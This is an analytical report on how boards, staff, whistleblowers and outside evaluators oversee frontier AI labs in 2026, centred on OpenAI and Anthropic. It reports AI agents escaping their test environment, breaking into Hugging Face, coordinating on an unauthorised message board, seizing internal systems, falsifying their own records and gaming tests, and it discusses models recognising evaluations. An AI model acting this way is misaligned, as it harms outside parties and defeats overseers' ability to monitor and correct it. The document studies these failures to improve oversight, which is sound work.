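A board can lose more information when safety staff are afraid to speak than when the team shrinks. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each has a 30% chance of telling the SSC. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 97%. With only five people, it falls to 83%. With ten people who are so afraid that each has only a 5% chance of speaking, it falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a survey of how the dismissals affected OpenAI's staff. The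 researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, while OpenAI says it didn't punish anyone for speaking.

As far as is known, the SSC has not publicly answered the letter, and no independent investigation of the dismissals has become public. The committee can demand reports from management, so it could have investigated confidentially. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

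### Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. According to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026), his post drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill.

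On 5 October he testified at a ten-hour hearing of the New York City Council. He said the labs had a startup culture of moving fast and fixing things later, and that this might suit a photo-sharing app but not the most powerful technology ever built. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture.

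Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, represented the company on a panel with staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, who told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were intent on safety. The companies were open to some of the council's proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already conceded part of Coxon's argument. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that, days after the resignation, Amodei said an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

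Coxon is a credible witness to how people inside the two labs work and talk. His forecast is a personal judgement, and other experts give lower figures. Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% within three years, but Coxon set no time limit, so the two estimates don't directly conflict. Coxon trained models and did not run the safety checks. The parts of his testimony that ABC News reports are about the industry's culture and the overall danger. They don't identify a test that Anthropic skipped or a report it kept from its board. This evidence can help a legislator decide whether to regulate, but it gives a director or evaluator little to investigate.

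### Did directors and evaluators lose information?

METR published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, about a month before the dismissals became public, so it still had Korbak as its main source during the investigation. Losing him could affect the next investigation. In a separate three-week pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting the live system, but METR hadn't checked the fixes. An evaluator in this position needs someone inside the company who will say if a fix didn't work. Korbak's replacement may be as frank as he was, or may say less for fear of being dismissed too.

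The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside auditors' access. At least some outside assessment has continued. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors, and Transluce has since agreed to place staff inside the company.

There is less evidence about the effect on directors, because boards don't publish what they read. Balesni says he had been discussing his work with directors, so his dismissal probably removed one of their sources of information. But there is no publicly documented case of a board missing a dangerous model because its lab had dissolved a safety team.

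In one reported case, the staff were still there and raised concerns, but their warning may not have gone beyond the executives. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to be fast so the models could be released on time. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August. It is not known whether the SSC had heard them. If it hadn't, hiring more safety staff would have helped only if they could reach the committee without going through the executives.

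The public has learned more from people who left. Leike revealed that his team had struggled to get computing power, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement helped expose the use of those agreements. Directors can read these warnings too, so a resignation letter may bring them a complaint that executives would have withheld if it had been made in a report. But former staff usually still have a duty of confidentiality, so they can more easily call a company careless than publish the test result that would prove it.

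In the example where a weakened team misses 30% of dangers, public warnings would have to reveal two-thirds of those dangers to bring the overall risk back to 19%. Former staff are unlikely to reveal that many for long, because their knowledge soon goes out of date. Someone who resigned in September can describe how the lab tested its last model but knows little about the one it will train in January.

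## What external evaluators can see and publish

An external evaluator, unlike a former employee, can test a lab's newest model, but the lab sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. These excerpts help show how an evaluator with its own staff, methods and reporting lines can still miss what the lab misses.

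### Following one evaluation from start to finish

The lab first chooses which version of the model to hand over. By default, OpenAI provides models that it intends to release or that are ready for use in its products, but it has sometimes shared earlier versions too. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page also mentions pre-release checkpoints in its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a lab's staff think an early version is too weak to be dangerous, they probably won't test it carefully themselves or offer it to anyone else.

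The lab then decides how much to reveal about that version. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluators have worked through an API, which lets them send requests to a model and read its answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards, and let several other organisations read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. An evaluator can ask for more, but only for things it knows about. If the lab's staff haven't noticed strange behaviour in an old set of training records, they won't suggest that the evaluator look there.

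Evaluators can't check everything, so they have to take some of the company's statements on trust. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

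If researchers misjudge how much AI helps them, a company estimate based on a staff survey will be wrong, and so will the estimate of any reviewer who accepts the survey. The reviewer in this case, METR (2026), instead criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is good evidence that a dependent evaluator can find fault with a lab's reasoning and publish the criticism, though it doesn't establish how much AI actually helps the researchers.

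Sometimes evaluators review a lab's experiments without running their own. OpenAI used this arrangement before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the method and results, because few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated the work. The reviewers found gaps, and OpenAI changed its procedure. But reviewers who start from the lab's list of experiments will find it easier to improve those experiments than to think of a missing one.

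Finally, the lab reviews the draft. The contract excerpts require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. This review can prevent mistakes, but it could also remove a correct finding if the lab wrongly disputes it.

The excerpts also treat anything a tester learns from using a model as confidential while the model is unreleased. Suppose a tester finds that a model hides its mistakes, and the lab decides to use the model only internally. The tester would need permission to warn other labs, which may be training models in similar ways. In one excerpt, the terms of the contract are also confidential, so a tester would need permission to tell readers what it was not allowed to say.

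OpenAI can refuse to let outside evaluators publish, but it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. The public can't count the reports that OpenAI delayed or narrowed, or that evaluators never proposed because they expected a refusal. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

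### Access for government institutes

OpenAI lists its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute separately from its contracts with private assessors. It names the two institutes together and doesn't give terms for either, so readers can't tell from its account which one sees more or what either may publish. Both may well have deeper access than a private tester, since governments can protect secrets and contribute expertise on weapons, but this is a guess.

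The clearest difference between CAISI and the British institute is that they answer to different governments. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that CAISI was about to get a new director. A new director or government could change what CAISI tests without affecting the British institute. The two are therefore less likely to lose access or change priorities at the same time, which makes having both more useful than having one institute twice the size.

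### Why the finished model comes too late

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues against testing only finished models, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might start running inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

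Suppose a lab starts training a model in January, its staff begin using early versions in March, and an evaluator receives the finished model in June. Even a perfect test in June couldn't prevent anything the model did in March. It might not detect the dangerous behaviour either, because later training could have removed it. The evaluator could then truthfully report that the finished model was safe, although an earlier version had been dangerous. Apollo says a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

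Many of these risks also depend on the lab's procedures. An evaluator with access only to the model can't find out whether monitors cover every internal use, or whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

Apollo wants to do the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Charnock and colleagues reach much the same view, and most of them work at GovAI, a research organisation that isn't one of OpenAI's assessors. They recommend starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

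### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test puts a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could get away with breaking a rule, and records what it does. The result is informative only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. A model that recognises the test may behave well because it is being watched. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Apollo gives it as another reason for wanting deeper access.

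A model's ability to recognise tests can also make a lab and its evaluator miss the same problems, because both often use similar invented situations. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model would misbehave in real use but recognises 30% of test sets and behaves well throughout them. When it doesn't recognise a set, the tests catch the problem 90% of the time, so the lab misses it 37% of the time overall. If the evaluator's tests are equally good but so different that recognising one set has no bearing on recognising the other, both miss the problem 14% of the time. If the tests are so similar that the model recognises either both sets or neither, both miss it 31% of the time. The evaluator then adds very little, even if it designed its tests without talking to the lab.

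METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR found the risk low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment of the model's alignment. Seeing the whole report doesn't solve this problem, because the lab can't disclose misbehaviour that its tests didn't bring out.

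More varied tests should help. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that no single research team can explore every useful idea for an evaluation. But if all artificial tests share a feature that a model can detect, the results could mislead every team, even if each designs its tests differently.

Evaluators can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on a convincing test. They can search records of what a model did during ordinary internal work, read its chain of thought, or examine the activity inside its network. These methods can fail too, since a model's written reasoning may leave things out and researchers may misinterpret its internal activity. They are less likely to fail for the same reason as a behavioural test, but all of them require more access than an API normally provides.

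### People who move between labs and evaluators

Good evaluators need to know how frontier models are made, which most people learn at the labs. A former lab researcher may know which records to ask for and notice when a reassuring explanation makes no technical sense. People also move from evaluators to labs, as Balesni and Wang did before OpenAI dismissed them, and can tell the lab what outsiders need to see.

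The movement can also leave a lab and its evaluator with the same assumptions about which dangers matter and which tests are convincing, even if everyone is honest. Two teams with the same training may both consider a test sensible and overlook the same alternative, just as programmers at different universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Job moves between labs and evaluators are a more ordinary problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. It also mentions Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. An evaluator might hesitate to embarrass a future employer, or judge former colleagues more kindly than a stranger would, though neither case shows that anyone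 softened a finding.

Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose supporters include several organisations that assess labs. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether they work for the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the assessment. They can truthfully answer no if they left the lab last month or expect to join it next month. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats an author's competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

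The standard also can't remove the fear of losing future access. Everyone at the organisation shares that fear, so replacing one member of the team wouldn't help.

### From a pledge to four pilots

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve many of these problems. They are employed by an outside organisation but work inside the lab, where they can use unreleased models, read internal records and talk to staff. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have long worked on site in similar ways.

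Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways past some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR also worked briefly inside OpenAI that summer, after the Hugging Face incident.

In September, Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

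Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would also test OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

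Assessing a safety case involves more than running a few tests on a finished model, but it starts from the lab's claims, which may omit dangers the lab hasn't thought of. Evaluators are more likely to find those dangers if they can look freely beyond the safety case.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. Most of the terms below come from the evaluators' announcements and from OpenAI's descriptions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

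| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Size unclear | Size unclear | Size unclear; OpenAI approves the members |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Model internals during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a monitoring assessment to follow | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
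| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Findings as the work progresses | Unclear | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Cooling-off | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol |
| Pay | Unclear | Unclear | METR says it accepts none for evaluations | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |

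OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the common protocol. Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs people can take for a while after an assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect the lab's secrets, for example by stopping an evaluator from going straight to a rival. A rule would also have to cover moves to the assessed lab to prevent evaluators' hopes of a job there from influencing the evaluation.

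The four organisations have different tasks, which should make them less likely to miss the same things. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire examines a model's internal activity, so its evidence doesn't depend entirely on how the model behaves in a test. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

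Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but a worried employee's account may never reach the public if the records don't settle the matter. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

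Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It can't publish results on internal-only models, where a problem may first appear, but the SSC will receive its complete findings. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee if talks with the company's staff fail. This gives the directors a source of information besides the executives they oversee, which neither OpenAI's old board nor the directors of HBOS could count on. But Transluce sees only what OpenAI lets it see, so its report to the committee could be honest and still omit a danger that the executives' reports also omit.

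### The argument over employee-like access

Critics welcomed the pilots but said OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. When employees contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

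These restrictions matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it has failed to ask about. Suppose Apollo's agreement covers records from one monitoring system, and an engineer knows that some agents bypass that system. Apollo might never request the missing records, but an informal conversation with the engineer could reveal the gap. If she has to speak through an approved channel, perhaps after seeing colleagues lose their jobs over outside contacts, she may not mention it.

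OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said they can ask to speak to more employees and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

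OpenAI has reasons to be careful, since an evaluator with free access to Slack would see product plans, personal information and techniques a rival could use, most of it irrelevant to safety. But the reply mainly defends the usefulness of the pilots, while the critics' complaint is about what Altman promised. The critics have support on that point from Transluce, one of the assessors, which says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, though it calls the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

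Apollo had argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted narrower terms in November. It calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but fears that the company is retreating from Altman's promise, because it presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning the promise. That fear will look mistaken if the broader assessments follow in 2027.

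Charnock and colleagues propose a more demanding standard. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the lab would have to explain any refusal. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The lab could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but could not redact a finding because it was unfavourable. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are far from continuous, although Apollo's terms do rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

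### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic's most substantial contribution so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews.

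The assessment began a month before Altman answered Amodei's pledge, so it is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. It showed that an outside team can work inside a frontier lab for 11 weeks, but Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement, and Anthropic has not yet shown that it will allow one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

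METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, because speeding up AI research could increase the risks from it. But outsiders can't check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

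The redactions were less harmful because METR had the right to describe what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the OpenAI contract excerpt, the terms themselves were confidential, so a tester would have needed permission even to explain the restriction.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

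METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of only the public report would have seen a confident statement that the factor was below two, with no sign of how close to two the private estimate was.

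## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test of every check

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a timeline of what its staff noticed and decided. METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation the same day, but it covered the agents' behaviour and not the people supervising them. Most of what the public knows about those people therefore comes from OpenAI.

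### What people knew and decided

The dates below come mainly from the technical report by OpenAI. The last column lists questions that the public record leaves open.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed or decided | Layer | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Staff in an unnamed team | Whom the team told |
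| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Security staff | Their reasons, and who accepted the advice |
| 4–6 July | The agents cause an outage; responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and fix the weaknesses they know of | Security staff and the leaders in charge of incident response | Whether the chief executive or the SSC heard |
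| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations | Unknown | Who approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice | None | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Outside OpenAI | |
| 19 July | Responders receive a new alert and begin stopping the evaluation | Security staff | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face | Security staff | When senior executives first heard |
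| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role and says it is briefing the SSC | Leadership and the SSC | When the SSC first heard |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research start work | External evaluators | Whether any outsider had tested the main model before |

OpenAI restarted the evaluations because it believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were communicating with one another again within two days.

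Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. The day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI, according to a Reuters timeline cited by The Decoder.

The alert of 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have first learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face.

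### Warnings that didn't reach the people in charge

OpenAI's monitoring tools produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so security staff had two chances to intervene before the break-in. But the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation to what their agents were doing, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

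OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought of models in many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if on-call staff had again advised letting the run continue.

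The larger problem was that information didn't reach leaders. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, a sign of a wider problem. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed.

OpenAI has acknowledged weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in its summary, published the same day, it wrote "should have".

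Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep was harsher, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* that humans, not the AI, had decided it was safe to carry on after the warning signs appeared. He is right that humans made the decisions, but they belonged to several groups that knew different things, and the people who restarted the evaluations in July may never have heard about what happened in May.

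The on-call staff also deserve some allowance for hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts they had handled before, or how many of those were harmless. If nearly all were, letting the run continue may have looked reasonable on 27 June. The quick restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service.

Senior executives may have had a more general warning. According to the House Democrats' letter, two employees had complained to them about monitoring. But nothing public shows that any senior executive was told before 19 July that agents were already breaking the rules.

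### The SSC and the outside evaluators

The SSC's involvement first became public on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said in its disclosure that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, Fortune (2026) reported.

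The SSC can halt a release, but this evaluation didn't require a release. OpenAI also describes the committee's job more broadly, as independent oversight of the company's safety and security practices, which would cover the events of 5 July. It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about those events, or whether its members asked for anything after the break-in that management hadn't already proposed.

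The Safety Advisory Group also appears late in the record. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take its findings to the group and the SSC once the review was complete. The findings may have helped them judge the repairs, but came too late to affect the restart.

On 26 June, the day before the alert, METR published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The model cheated heavily in those tests, which was a relevant warning, but METR could not see what OpenAI's agents were doing in other evaluations.

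About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models it plans to release, so they would not normally have received this one. There is no public evidence that any of them did.

GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, two days after the restart and two days before the break-in. The people who approved the launch may or may not have known about the previous weekend's outage.

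### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. One of their contacts at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, whom the company later dismissed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

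The three spent six days at OpenAI. They were allowed to examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, such as what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it. None of the questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

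As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the lab's models. That use was worth about $400,000 because there was so much material to read. The agents' work filled about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). To read them all in six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day.

They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that had taken part in the attack was helping to investigate it. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious request as routine, and the AI analyst didn't make the deception clear. METR's chief scientist called the models "very credulous".

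METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. Even an honest model might overlook a kind of misbehaviour that it is prone to itself. Separate employers and reporting lines don't remove this shared cause of failure.

OpenAI could also cut any non-public information from the report. METR had collected more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30. METR marked important cuts and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions.

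The investigators also disclosed a concern that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Was this an independent investigation?

Critics thought the team was too small and its scope too narrow. Some objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI set the terms, could redact the report and can decide whether to invite METR again.

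The scope left out some of the most serious events. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that METR couldn't examine this and that OpenAI has published little about it. The article quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubted that agents had left unauthorised copies of themselves running inside OpenAI but argued that the public evidence can't rule it out.

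The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR could do neither with the main model in this case. OpenAI said it had also shut its own researchers out of that model for security reasons.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, however, and it invited METR's investigators back twice. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents. They found 15 about the attack and could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity.

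OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, for a third visit. METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board that week. The team learned only on this visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records, so an investigation that ended after the original two days would have missed this.

The 91-page report that came out of these visits was unflattering to OpenAI. It described about 700 agents joining the attack and found no case of an agent trying to alert a human. It also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. By the time of the attack, they could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could disguise their cheating.

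No US law required OpenAI to allow the investigation. METR's investigators were free enough to contradict the company about its agents, so their findings on that subject are fairly strong evidence. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's supervision, so the findings are not evidence about it. METR also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check the report's claims.

### A cascade among staff and few checks above them

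The best-supported explanation for the failure among OpenAI's own staff is a cascade, in which people saw the warning signs in May and June but what they knew didn't reach the leaders responsible for the response in July. Better judgement by those leaders might still have prevented the restart, but they were working from an incomplete account, like the HBOS directors who read favourable reports on the bank's loans.

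The race to release models may have been a common cause that made this worse. If executives did put speed first when the two employees complained, that race had weakened a check on models that weren't yet ready for release. The restart came only a day after the repairs, which also suggests haste. But OpenAI hasn't explained the timing, and no public document shows that a deadline influenced the on-call staff in June or the restart in July.

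The staff may also have shared a mistaken idea of what they were dealing with. OpenAI says it hadn't yet understood what the unauthorised communication meant for its ability to contain the agents. Someone who sees an incident as a software fault will fix the software and carry on. More reviewers with the same idea would probably have approved the restart too.

As far as is known, nobody asked the Safety Advisory Group or an outside evaluator to examine the main model before the break-in. Its developers were using it for research, so it could run for weeks without reaching the stage when release checks normally begin.

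A check that doesn't apply to some models can still produce correlated failure. Imagine three layers that each miss 10% of the dangerous models they examine, independently of one another. If they examine every model, all three miss 0.1%. Now suppose that 30% of dangerous models stay inside the company, where only the first layer examines them. The chance that a dangerous model gets past every check rises to about 3.1%:

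0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.0307

The second and third layers now each miss 37% of all dangerous models, because they never examine the internal ones. If their misses were independent, all three layers would fail together only 1.4% of the time. The true figure is more than double that because the same models escape both later layers. Adding a fourth check before release would lower it only to about 3.0%, but letting one of the later layers examine internal models would lower it to about 0.4%.

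These numbers are invented, but the gap isn't unique to OpenAI. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI's framework worked faster on Astra, a model the company did plan to release. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests over the previous few days that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Hugging Face attack had already put everyone on alert, but it does show that the company could act quickly on test results once they reached people with the authority to do so.

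OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, not only as a reaction to the attack. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements for it.

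Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also clarifying who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes address the cascade directly, because staff can stop a run before the information reaches anyone senior. The rules still depend on the monitors classifying an alert as severe.

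The SSC is the hardest layer to classify. If nobody told its members about the compromise of 5 July, they were at the end of the same cascade as the leaders below them. If they knew and let the evaluations restart, they made the same mistake as those leaders. Investigators with legal powers may be able to find out what the members knew. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

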